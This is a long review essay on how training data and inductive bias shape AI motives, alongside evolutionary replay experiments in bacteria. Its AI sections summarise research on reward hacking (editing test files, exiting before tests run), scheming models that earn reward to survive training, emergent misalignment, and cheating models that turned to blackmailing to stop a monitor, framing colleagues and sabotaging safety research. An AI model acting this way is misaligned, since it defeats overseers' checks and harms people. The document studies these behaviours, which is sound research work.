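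Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining reduced the harmful behavior by 63%. Swapping the "better" and "worse" labels on those pairs reduced it by 78%. Twenty AI models had written the answers, and removing the data from the four worst models reduced the behavior by 84%. The probe worked best and cost about $30 to run, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for an AI judge that read every pair.

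In many of the top-ranked pairs, the "better" answer complied with a harmful request and the "worse" one refused, so the cause closely resembled the effect. Xiao and Aranguri also already knew which behavior they were tracing. To find unknown behaviors, they propose grouping test prompts and training pairs that involve similar changes in the model's internal activity. Grouping them this way revealed that compliance with harmful requests had increased, but they don't claim that it would have uncovered the role of formatting instructions. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* reports a way to predict, before any training, which behaviors a preference dataset will amplify. The predictions account for about 90% of the variation in what the model learns.

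### When removing the obvious examples does nothing

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tried to remove a model's habits, such as using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid, by filtering its training data. They had an AI judge read all 25,000 examples in a sample of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. For each habit, they removed the examples that the judge, a probe or a gradient method ranked highest, then retrained the model. This rarely worked better than removing examples at random. The main exception was refusing harmful requests.

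Only about 0.2% of the examples combined the word "valid" with words like "feelings" or "concern". Removing the top-ranked 10% of all examples did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" less often. When Rosser and Lee removed the bold type from every example, the model kept using it. Most of the habits also appeared in a model they fine-tuned only on coding problems.

The same methods succeeded on a planted case, so a method that passes a planted test can still fail on ordinary habits. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones, and training on the mix made the model give harmful answers 19% of the time. The judge found 97% of the bad examples, and the harmful answers disappeared after retraining without the flagged examples.

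Rosser and Lee suspect that Olmo 3 had already learned most of these habits in midtraining, as parts of an assistant-like character, and that almost any fine-tuning on an assistant's answers brings out the whole character. If so, they were searching data from the wrong training stage. They used a version of fine-tuning that takes less compute, on 1% of the data, so the full process may give different results.

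### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

In another version of Olmo 3, researchers have traced an increase in sycophancy to preference tuning but still can't identify the examples responsible. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked the model factual questions, then challenged its correct answers with remarks such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference tuning and 32% of the time afterward.

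The preference data contain no examples of this behavior. Of about 260,000 pairs, only 11 include a user correcting a fact, and in those the user is usually asking for an update the model missed. An AI judge read every pair and found that the better answers agreed with the user slightly less often than the worse ones (5.9% versus 6.4%).

The cause was the choice of models that wrote the answers. In about half the pairs, as in the data for Olmo 3 Think, a large Qwen model had written the better answer and a much smaller one the worse. The large model was 22.5 times as likely to give in when challenged. Preference tuning makes a model more like the writer of the better answers and less like the writer of the worse ones, apparently even in ways that don't show in any single answer. When Blank and colleagues trained on these pairs alone, the rate was 35%. When they swapped the labels, it fell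 to 0.6%. They also tried 15 different pairs of writers and found that

ln(s_C / s_R)

accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy. Here s_C and s_R are the sycophancy rates of the models that wrote the better and worse answers.

Blank and colleagues then used Xiao and Aranguri's probe method to remove up to 60,000 pairs, but the sycophancy remained. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to produce the full effect, so a developer could delete more than 70% of the dataset at random without reducing the effect. A rise of 20 percentage points spread over 75,000 pairs averages less than 0.0003 points per pair, which is too small to detect by leaving out a single pair.

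A complete record would still help here, because it lists which model wrote each answer. A developer could measure how sycophantic those models are and predict the result fairly well. But the developer would need the notes about where the data came from, because reading the pairs would not reveal which models wrote them.

### A love of cats in lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can pick up a trait from data that appear meaningless, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. A program discards any answer that contains anything but numbers in the right format. The researchers then train a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining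 lists. When asked for its favorite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before training.

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. It was strongest when they trained a small add-on to the weights, a technique called LoRA, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions that accompanied the numbers. Under the best conditions, a model that had learned a preference for wolves mentioned them in 50% of its answers when the standard opening instruction called it Qwen, as in training. When the instruction called it ChatGPT, the rate was at most 20%.

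In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) nonetheless produced the effect while training all the weights of a small model, Pythia-160M. They also found it between models that did not start as copies of each other, though it was usually much weaker. They looked at students that had shifted toward the teacher's animal more than any student in a comparison group. The typical shift among these students was 35 percentage points when teacher and student began as the same model, and 0.8 points when the two had different starting weights and had seen their pretraining data in a different order.

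To find out what transmits the preference, Tang and colleagues counted how often the teacher began its lists with each number. They then made new lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. In Pythia models, these lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect. In OLMo models, they kept only 5% to 36%, so the order or context of the numbers must matter more there.

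Someone could therefore read every list and find nothing wrong with any of them. A statistician who compared thousands of lists with those of an ordinary model might notice that some numbers were too common, but could not tell that this had to do with cats without training a student and questioning it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that even a test of the student for the teacher's trait can miss it, because the trait can appear in the student as a different one.

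## Inductive bias: how the same data can teach different goals

Data attribution starts from an observed behavior. It can't tell us which of two motives lies behind that behavior if every training example fits both equally well. By Bayes' theorem, such examples don't change the odds between the motives, however long the log is. The odds then depend only on the prior, which for a neural network means its inductive bias.

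### Collecting coins or running right

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play it, rewarding them only for reaching the coin. In every training level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents still got past the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

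"Get the coin", "go right" and "go to the wall" all earned the same reward in training. Further tests suggested that the agent had learned "go right" rather than "go to the wall", but nobody could have worked that out from the training log. A person reading the log would probably have guessed that the agent wanted the coin, because coins are worth collecting in most games. The network had no such background knowledge, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

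In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, although the training rewards had not favored color over shape.

More varied data can distinguish between the candidate goals. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents learned to find coins anywhere in a level after training with coins scattered over only its rightmost fifth. But a prior can persist despite some contrary evidence. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, then trained others with the cheese scattered over larger and larger areas around that corner. The agents kept relying on location until the area was quite large.

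### Do networks prefer simple goals?

A common hypothesis is that neural networks favor simple functions. One way to make this exact is to measure a function's complexity by k, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, and give the function a prior probability proportional to 2⁻ᵏ. A function that needs ten more bits is then about a thousand times less probable. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) cites some indications that modern networks have this kind of bias, but leaves open whether it extends to all short programs.

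This is hard to apply to motives, because the length of a description depends on what the model has already learned. "Go right" may be short for a network trained on only one game. For a language model trained on text about reinforcement learning, "get a high score from the grader" and "do what the user asked" may both be short, but nobody knows how many bits each would take.

Pretraining can also change how a network generalizes from later data. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) analyzes this effect in very simple networks. Depending on the weights after pretraining, fine-tuning can behave more like a method that keeps the sum of the squared weights small, or more like one that keeps the sum of their absolute values small. The second method tends to rely on fewer inputs.

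Suppose two cues always occur together in training, with strengths of 2 and 1, and the right output is 2. A network with weights of 0.8 and 0.4 gives that output (0.8 × 2 + 0.4 × 1), and so does a network with weights of 1 and 0. Of all the weights that fit the data, the first pair has the smallest sum of squares and the second has the smallest sum of absolute values. If the second cue later appears alone, at the same strength, the first network outputs 0.4 and the second network outputs 0.

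Real language models are far more complicated, but their starting points matter too. Reward models built from Gemma and from Llama still had different values after training on the same human choices.

### Three motives that can earn the same reward

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, uses a causal diagram to try to predict which motives training will produce. In the diagram for the coding agent described earlier, test results and a reward model's score determine the reward, and the reward determines which motives still influence the agent once it is in use. We can then put any candidate motive on the diagram and ask whether acting on it would cause training to reinforce it.

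Three kinds of motive do as well as possible on this test:

- **Reward-seeking.** The agent wants reward itself, or something closely tied to it, such as continuing to influence what the AI does after training.
- **Scheming.** The agent wants something that it can get only if it survives training, such as a world full of paperclips. It earns reward in the meantime so that developers will put it to use.
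- **A patchwork of habits.** The agent wants to pass tests when it writes code, to please when a reward model is judging, and so on. Together, these habits earn the maximum reward on the training tasks.

The motive the developers intended may not be among those that earn full reward. If some tests are wrong, an agent that simply does what the user asked will miss some reward.

Whether training reinforces a motive can also depend on what the agent is able to do. Suppose an agent wants the reward recorded in the log file to be high. Training will reinforce this motive as long as the agent's best way to achieve it is to pass the tests. If the agent learns to edit the log file instead, without affecting the reward that training uses, training will stop reinforcing the motive.

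To choose among equally successful motives, Mallen and Shlegeris turn to what they call implicit priors. These point in different directions.

| Consideration | What it favors |
|---|---|
| One goal that applies everywhere may take fewer weights to store than many separate habits | Reward-seeking and scheming |
| A great many different long-term goals would all lead to scheming | Scheming |
| Habits need less reasoning than plans, and seeking reward directly needs less than scheming | The patchwork, then reward-seeking |
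| A schemer in training may never need to do anything but earn reward, so its other goal may fade | Reward-seeking |
| Developers describe the behavior they want, and the network has learned to imitate people | The intended motive |

This list is useful, but without numbers we can't combine its rows into an overall prediction. Two people can read the same training record and expect different motives if one is persuaded more by simplicity and the other by speed.

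Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* divides reward-seeking further. In basic reinforcement learning, the signal that reinforces an action is its return, the sum of the rewards that follow it:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number up to 1 that discounts later rewards. Developers of language models often give a single reward at the end of an attempt. With γ equal to 1, every action then has the same return, so an agent that cares only about its current action's return behaves just like one that cares about the reward for the whole attempt. A developer could not tell from such a log which kind of agent a model was. Redwood Research suggests that an agent that cares only about its current action's return might be safer, because it would be nearly impossible to seize power with a single action.

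Mallen has since written that the model leaves out reflection and deliberation, which might be the main cause of AI motives. He also expects cultural processes to matter once AIs can remember more and communicate better with each other. Much of this would happen after training, so even a complete training record would not contain it.

### Insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes and not warn the user about them. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*). Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

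The narrow goal "put security holes in code" and the general goal "harm people" both fit every example in the training data. Soligo and colleagues concluded in 2026 that the general one is easier to learn. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* gives some related evidence. It reports training one model on one dataset with 29 learning schedules, none of which produced a model that fitted the data at least as well and was also better aligned in general.

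*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes two other explanations of the effect. One is that fine-tuning strengthens a misaligned character already present in the network, and the other is that the network responds to the intentions the data imply. The researchers consider the question open because each theory is based on different models, data and training methods. When they trained eight models on 13 datasets in the same way, models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways.

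The effect is also more fragile than early reports suggested. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately. Most of this apparent recovery depended on the length of the answers in the training data. After the researchers evened out the lengths and kept the meaning the same, they could make the models misaligned and aligned again over several cycles. Someone who judged the examples by their meaning would have missed that length strongly affected what the models learned from them.

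A network can also learn something between the narrow lesson and the general one. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer when told that the user was bored on a road trip, but it gave one 8.7% of the time when told that the user was bored on a fishing trip. They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. With 20% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the usual test questions, but to 22.3% of the same questions when it had to format its answer as Python code.

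### The same answers with a different request

Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code but changed the requests, so that users asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. These models did not become broadly misaligned on the usual tests.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, turned this into a general technique. In their simplest experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in all capitals, and it began answering other questions the same way. They then trained a new model on the same answers, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" added to every example. When tested without the instruction, this model replied in English, often still in capitals. When the added instruction was to use capitals instead, the model learned to reply in Spanish without the capitals.

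Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the trait less surprising. Training pushes less on tokens to which the network already gives high probability. If a model would begin an answer in Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 99% of the time with it, the instruction reduces the push toward the first Spanish token from 0.99 to 0.01. The instruction doesn't make capitals any more likely, so the push toward them stays strong.

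They tested this idea by first teaching a small model that "Alice" writes in capitals and "Bob" writes in Spanish. An instruction that relied on this invented fact worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned the fact. The effect of one set of examples therefore depended on what the model had learned earlier, as we would expect if earlier training sets the prior.

Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) applied the technique to cheating. The researchers trained a model on programs that passed the visible test but failed on other inputs, using training prompts that asked for such programs. The model cheated less and solved more problems than one trained on the same programs without the request.

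In most of their experiments, they could partly predict which instructions would work by checking how strongly each one produced the bad behavior before training. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. Small changes in wording still mattered a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better against sycophancy than "Respond as if the above solution is correct", a difference that seems hard to predict from the text.

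### When cheating is allowed

Anthropic found a similar effect in reinforcement learning. In a November 2025 study, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on coding tasks where the models could pass by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) explains that the models that learned to cheat also began to reason about harmful goals and to sabotage safety research. When the prompt described the cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated but did not develop the wider misalignment.

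Jose and Stastny reproduced this with Llama-3.3-70B. They made the tests wrong for 103 programming problems, so that honest solutions would fail. A model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by copying the expected answers into its code. The researchers trained the model five times in each condition. The models that learned to cheat became more willing to blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system, and to frame a colleague for breaking the law. When the training prompt included the statement "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", the models ended up with misalignment scores very similar to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

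The log would show a model cheating and earning reward in both conditions, along with the extra statement that distinguishes them. But someone who didn't know about inoculation could easily have expected praise for reward hacking in the prompt to make the model worse.

Results differ between experiments. Jose and Stastny note that another replication found no measurable benefit from inoculation. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained two other models, Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b, on a varied set of coding tasks that allowed cheating. Both learned to cheat, including on unfamiliar kinds of task, and sought reward more than before, but neither became egregiously misaligned.

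Inoculation may also hide a trait without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when they presented the same questions as class material, the average rate rose to 7.1%. GPT-4o, trained on the same data, reached only 0.3%.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

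If two motives predict the same behavior in training, we can try to create a situation where they predict different behavior. Højmark and colleagues did this in the promise-breaking experiment described earlier, by changing what copies of o3 believed about their grader.

Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. In their invented documents, the grader preferred one style, while users, OpenAI's leadership or European law favored the opposite one. They needed this contrast because a model may assume that different authorities agree. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favored a certain style and concluded that the leadership must want it too.

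They tested four checkpoints and averaged the results over 14 coding evaluations. Later checkpoints tended to side with the grader more, while the balance between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations, and results were mixed on the other two. This is good evidence that reward-seeking grew during the run, but it comes from a single run of one model. The method also requires fine-tuning the model, which might change it in unintended ways.

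Højmark and colleagues then examined versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. On one set of short programming tasks, the shift toward the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi. The documents were about OpenAI and may have influenced Kimi less because another company made it. But Redwood Research also had the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster. Two models can therefore learn the same cheat and still differ greatly in how much the grader's preferences affect their behavior.

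### Can developers measure the prior, or choose it?

These experiments suggest that the prior need not make inference from history hopeless. If developers can measure how a network tends to generalize, and can change that tendency before reinforcement learning, then our ignorance of the prior is a gap that more research can close.

Jose and Stastny give the reply some support. They trained Llama on about 19,000 invented documents saying that AIs that hack their rewards prefer consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. They then used reinforcement learning to teach the model to cheat, and it gave consequentialist reasons much more often. Without the documents, learning to cheat made no meaningful difference to the model's ethics. With them, the model generalized in the way the researchers had chosen in advance.

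Their main experiment, however, backfired. They wrote about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as compatible with good behavior, to inoculate the model against misalignment before reinforcement learning began. This appeared to work, since the model spoke well of reward hacking, defended this view in debates and approved of its own cheating. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had never seen the documents.

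Jose and Stastny think it is easier to add a new association than to override one that pretraining has established, such as the link between cheating and being bad. They tested only one model, and a developer could use far more documents than they did. But anyone who had measured the model's prior by asking it questions would have predicted wrongly.

The reply is still right that the gap is empirical. Researchers can copy the network, retrain it and put it in new situations, which nobody can do with an early human. But what they learn comes from the new experiments, and it is hard to know how far the results apply to other models. They also have to think of the rival motives first and find a situation in which those motives lead to different actions.

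This is hardest for the motives that matter most. One proposal, which Redwood Research calls an "honest test", is to give an AI real control over its own training inside a sealed environment and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. In theory, a reward-seeker would do so even if it knew developers would then refuse to use it. A schemer and an AI that simply wanted to behave well would both have reason to hold back. The AI may also suspect the offer is a trick. If developers respond to a failed test by training against the behavior, they may only teach the next version to distrust such offers.

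## Replaying evolution

The last of the four questions about a system's history is whether it could have gone differently. A developer can train an AI model again with a different seed and compare the results, but rerunning evolution began as a thought experiment.

### Gould's tape

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), Stephen Jay Gould asked his readers to imagine rewinding the tape of life, erasing what had happened, and playing it again. *A network analysis of early arthropod evolution* quotes his suggestion to start in the seas of the Burgess Shale, a Canadian fossil bed more than 500 million years old, and "see if the repetition looks at all like the original". One of the animals there, *Pikaia*, may be an ancestor of all vertebrates. Others, such as *Opabinia*, seem to have been just as well adapted but died out. Gould suspected that the survivors had won something like a lottery. He doubted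 "that anything like *Homo sapiens* would ever evolve again", even in a million replays.

In *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006), the philosopher John Beatty distinguishes two claims in Gould's argument. The first, unpredictability, is that identical populations in identical environments may evolve differently, because different mutations arise or the same ones arise in a different order. The second, causal dependence, is that the outcome depends on particular earlier states. A marble at the bottom of a bowl could have rolled there from anywhere inside the rim, so its position doesn't show where it started. But whales, which like fish have no legs, still carry the remains of a pelvis from their four-legged ancestors.

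We can write both claims in terms of P(O | S), the probability of outcome O from starting state S:

- Unpredictability: P(O | S) is greater than 0 but less than 1.
- Causal dependence: P(O | S₁) differs from P(O | S₂).

Causal dependence and unpredictability can each occur without the other. If two bowls stand side by side, the marble's starting point completely determines which one it ends up in, so the result is predictable. If we choose the bowl by tossing a coin, the result is unpredictable but doesn't depend on where the marble was before. Gould believed evolution has both properties.

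### Conway Morris and convergence

The paleontologist Simon Conway Morris, who also studied the Burgess Shale, drew the opposite conclusion, that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited". His main evidence is convergent evolution, in which lineages independently evolve similar features. Saber teeth, for example, evolved at least three times among the carnivores, and also once each in the creodonts, an extinct group, and in South American marsupials. In *Evolution* (2010), Conway Morris adds that bacteria and archaea, two very different groups of single-celled organisms, each evolved a rotating motor for swimming.

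Some cases look much like replays. Beatty describes a study by Jonathan Losos and colleagues of *Anolis* lizards on Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico. No species lives on more than one of the islands, but each island has a short-legged species that creeps along twigs and a long-legged one that runs on tree trunks and the ground.

However, all these lizards inherited similar bodies and ways of developing from a common ancestor. Their convergence is good evidence that this kind of lizard tends to evolve in these ways, but much weaker evidence that any animal would. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) makes this objection and gives an example where the starting points differed more. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur, both dig grubs out of wood, but the woodpecker uses a beak and a long tongue, while the aye-aye uses chisel-like teeth and a long,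 flexible finger.

The objection is weaker for the swimming motor, because bacteria and archaea are so distantly related. But Blount and colleagues also point out that we rarely know how many lineages faced the same conditions without evolving the trait. Five origins of saber teeth would be impressive if six lineages had the opportunity, but much less so if five hundred did. Many animals, such as elephants, the platypus and hominins, also evolved only once.

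### Adaptation, chance and history in bacteria

Researchers who work with bacteria can choose the starting points and count the failures. In 1988 Richard Lenski began the Long-Term Evolution Experiment (LTEE) by founding twelve populations of *Escherichia coli* from a single clone. Every day since then, someone has moved 1% of each population into fresh liquid containing a little glucose.

Michael Travisano, Lenski and colleagues used these populations in 1995 to separate the effects of adaptation, chance and history. After 2,000 generations on glucose, they took one clone from each population and founded three new populations from it. All 36 new populations then spent 1,000 generations on a different sugar, maltose. The invented numbers below, for three of the founders, illustrate the design. Fitness here means the rate of growth in competition with a standard strain.

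| Founder | Fitness on maltose at the start | Fitness of its three populations at the end |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 1.18, 1.20, 1.22 |
| B | 0.9 | 1.17, 1.21, 1.22 |
| C | 1.1 | 1.19, 1.21, 1.23 |

Adaptation raises average fitness from 0.9 to about 1.2. Populations with the same founder end up as much as 0.05 apart, and only chance can explain this, since they shared a starting point and an environment. The effect of history is the difference that remains between groups with different founders. These groups began up to 0.4 apart, but their final averages are within 0.01 of each other, so adaptation has almost erased the effect of history.

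The real populations also converged in fitness, despite large initial differences. But Travisano and colleagues found that chance and history had a stronger influence on cell size, which was only weakly related to fitness. Selection can therefore make one trait repeatable while another trait of the same organism still depends on chance and history.

### One population in twelve

The twelve original populations have also evolved in similar ways. According to *What is adaptation by natural selection*, a typical population became about 70% fitter over 50,000 generations, while two typical populations differ in fitness by only a few percent. The main exception involves citrate, which is present in the liquid at about twelve times the concentration of glucose. *E. coli* normally can't use citrate as food when oxygen is present. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*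 (Blount, 2011) traces this high concentration to a recipe from around 1950. The recipe's inventor added citrate because it helped penicillin kill bacteria, and nobody later had a reason to reduce the amount.

In January 2003, one of the twelve flasks turned unusually cloudy. The laboratory suspected contamination, threw the population away and restarted it from a sample frozen at generation 33,000. Within weeks the flask was cloudy again, and tests showed the bacteria were *E. coli* that had evolved to eat citrate. Weak citrate-eaters had appeared by generation 31,500. They made up 19% of the population at generation 32,500 but only about 1% at generation 33,000, probably because their rivals had become better at using glucose. The citrate-eaters then improved and took over the population.

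The immediate cause was a duplication that put a copy of an inactive gene next to a stretch of DNA that switched it on when oxygen was present. The gene makes a protein that carries citrate into the cell. By then each population had gone through billions of mutations, so any ordinary one-step mutation should have occurred many times in each of the twelve.

Two explanations for why only one population had succeeded were plausible. The trait might need a single, extremely rare mutation that could occur at any time, or it might need earlier mutations that had accumulated in this population by chance. Lenski's group had frozen a sample of every population every 500 generations and could revive the bacteria to replay evolution from those points. Replays from every generation should be equally likely to succeed if the first explanation was right, but replays from later generations should do better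 if the second was.

### The citrate replays

Blount, Borland and Lenski published three such experiments in 2008. In the first, they founded 72 populations from revived clones and let them evolve for about 3,700 generations under the original conditions. In the other two, they spread very large numbers of cells on plates where citrate was the main food and watched for colonies, for 59 days in one experiment and 45 in the other. The table shows how many replays produced citrate-eaters.

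| Starting generation | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15,000 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 800 |
| 20,000 to 25,000 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 60 | 2 of 400 |
| 27,000 to 30,000 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 90 | 2 of 800 |
| 30,500 to 32,500 | 4 of 30 | 5 of 150 | 4 of 800 |
| Total | 4 of 72 | 5 of 340 | 8 of 2,800 |

None of the 852 replays from the first 15,000 generations succeeded, compared with 13 of the 980 from generation 30,500 onward. The third experiment was not statistically significant by itself, mainly because a clone from generation 20,000 produced two of the experiment's eight successes. But if all generations had been equally likely to succeed, the three results together would have had a probability of less than 1 in 10,000. Blount concludes that at least one preparatory mutation had arisen by generation 20,000.

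The replays are evidence for both of Gould's claims. The chance of evolving citrate use depended on the starting generation, but nearly 99% of the replays from the latest generations failed. The earlier mutations made citrate use possible in practice, but far from certain.

The first experiment was too small to establish this. Only six of its populations started from the original ancestor, and even if each had a 39% chance of evolving citrate use, all six would fail about 5% of the time. The plates provided a much stricter test. Blount and colleagues examined 8.4 trillion ancestral cells and found no citrate-eaters.

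Later work has partly explained what changed. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) studied the conditions that allowed the trait to survive. According to Blount and colleagues' summary, eating citrate would have been slightly beneficial to the ancestor, but early citrate-eaters would have lost out to rivals that were rapidly getting better at using glucose. Those improvements then made citrate use harmful. It became slightly beneficial again only after further mutations, some of which seem to have helped the bacteria use acetate, a waste product of other cells. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* adds that large improvements had become rare by then, so weak citrate-eaters had time to improve. The trait's value therefore changed twice, although the experimenters kept the conditions constant.

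### Was the delay an artifact?

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, argue that Lenski's method caused the long wait. They gave *E. coli* citrate with little or no other food, and either left the bacteria there or transferred them weekly instead of daily. They obtained 46 independent citrate-eating mutants, the earliest after 12 generations. The mutations were of the same kind as in Lenski's population, and several of the mutants came from the strain Lenski had started with.

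They argue that daily transfers left the bacteria little time to benefit from citrate after the glucose ran out. Each transfer discarded 99% of the population, which would have included most of the early, slow-growing citrate-eaters. Van Hofwegen and colleagues conclude that the trait's rarity was an artifact, and say that Lenski's experiments "negate Gould's theory of contingency".

Blount and colleagues reply in their review that isolating these mutants took "prolonged, intense, and focused selection". This is fair, but the design of the replays is a better answer. In each of the three experiments, bacteria from early and late generations faced the same conditions, so the conditions can't explain why the late ones succeeded more often. Van Hofwegen and colleagues changed the environment, whereas Blount, Borland and Lenski changed the starting point. The probability of an outcome can depend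 on both, so we should write it as P(O | S, E), where E is the environment.

Van Hofwegen and colleagues also provide evidence for causal dependence. They point out that Lenski's strain is missing five letters of DNA in a gene called *dcuS*, so it needs another mutation before it can use citrate efficiently. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, a 2025 comment on the dispute, explains that another common laboratory strain, K-12, doesn't need this mutation. A chance deletion in the strain's ancestry, long before the experiment began, therefore made the trait harder to evolve.

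The challenge still matters because it shows how easily we can exaggerate contingency. Someone who saw only Lenski's twelve flasks might have thought that *E. coli* could almost never evolve aerobic citrate use, when a different feeding schedule could produce it within weeks.

### How repeatable is evolution?

Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 laboratory studies of 17 species. Populations that started out the same usually changed in similar ways, especially in overall fitness, but they differed more in other traits and in their genes. Populations that did equally well in the environment where they evolved often performed differently when researchers moved them to another. Populations converged less completely when they had spent longer apart or had lived in less similar environments.

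Replays can also correct predictions based only on early fitness. In another of Lenski's populations, one lineage eventually displaced a second that had been fitter early on. When researchers replayed the competition from early clones, they found that the eventual winners were more likely to produce highly beneficial mutations.

More recent experiments show the same mixture. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* reports that starving populations evolved in very similar ways, but that the benefit of many mutations depended on which others had come first. In *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history*, Smith, Smith and colleagues found that distant ancestry and recent adaptation both affected fitness, but only the effect of recent adaptation was predictable. According to *Ecology drives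 the degree of convergence in the gene expression*, a 2026 study of fishes, the remaining task is to predict when evolution will repeat itself.

### Why nobody can replay human motives

With bacteria, researchers can estimate how likely a trait was to evolve from a given starting point and find roughly when that probability changed. To do this, they need copies of the ancestor, a controlled environment and many attempts. They have none of these for human motives. They can read ancient DNA but can't revive the person it came from. Other people were also a large part of each person's environment, so a replay would need whole societies. Replaying 31,500 human generations would take about 900,000 years.

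We have the result of only one run of evolution, and it is a biased sample. Only intelligent creatures can ask how intelligence evolved, so our existence is very weak evidence that intelligence was likely to evolve.

Convergence in other animals can help us predict widely shared motives. Birds and mammals evolved parental care separately, for example, so something like it would probably appear in many replays. We have no comparable evidence about a wish to be remembered by strangers after death. If cell size in Travisano's bacteria is any guide, the motives that mattered least to reproduction would vary most between replays, and we could not predict them however well we knew the selection pressures.

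## Rerunning AI training

Nobody can rerun human evolution, but AI developers can rerun training as often as they can afford to. With a complete training record, they can also choose exactly what to change between runs.

### Four kinds of replay

Here, a training run's recipe means its data, code and settings, but not its seed. A developer can rerun a recipe in at least four ways.

| Replay | What changes | What the developer can learn |
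|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat | Nothing | Whether the record fully determines the model |
| New seed | Starting weights and data order | How much models from one recipe differ |
| New data order | Data order only | How much the order matters for these starting weights |
| Fork from a checkpoint | Random choices after the checkpoint | How much was still undecided at that point |

A new data order and a fork both test what Beatty calls unpredictability, because runs that start from the same state may end in different ones. To test causal dependence, the developer has to compare starting points, for example by forking from an early checkpoint and a late one, as in the citrate replays. A new seed changes both the starting point and the later events, so it can't separate their effects.

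### When the same seed gives a different model

An exact repeat of a training run often produces a different model, even though the seed determines the computer's "random" choices. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains that this happens because computers round the result of nearly every calculation, so the order of a sum can affect the answer. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101. The chips that train neural networks add thousands of numbers in parallel, and different chips combine them in different orders.

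According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), developers can usually make training repeatable on one platform by choosing settings carefully, but those settings generally don't guarantee identical results on a different chip or software version.

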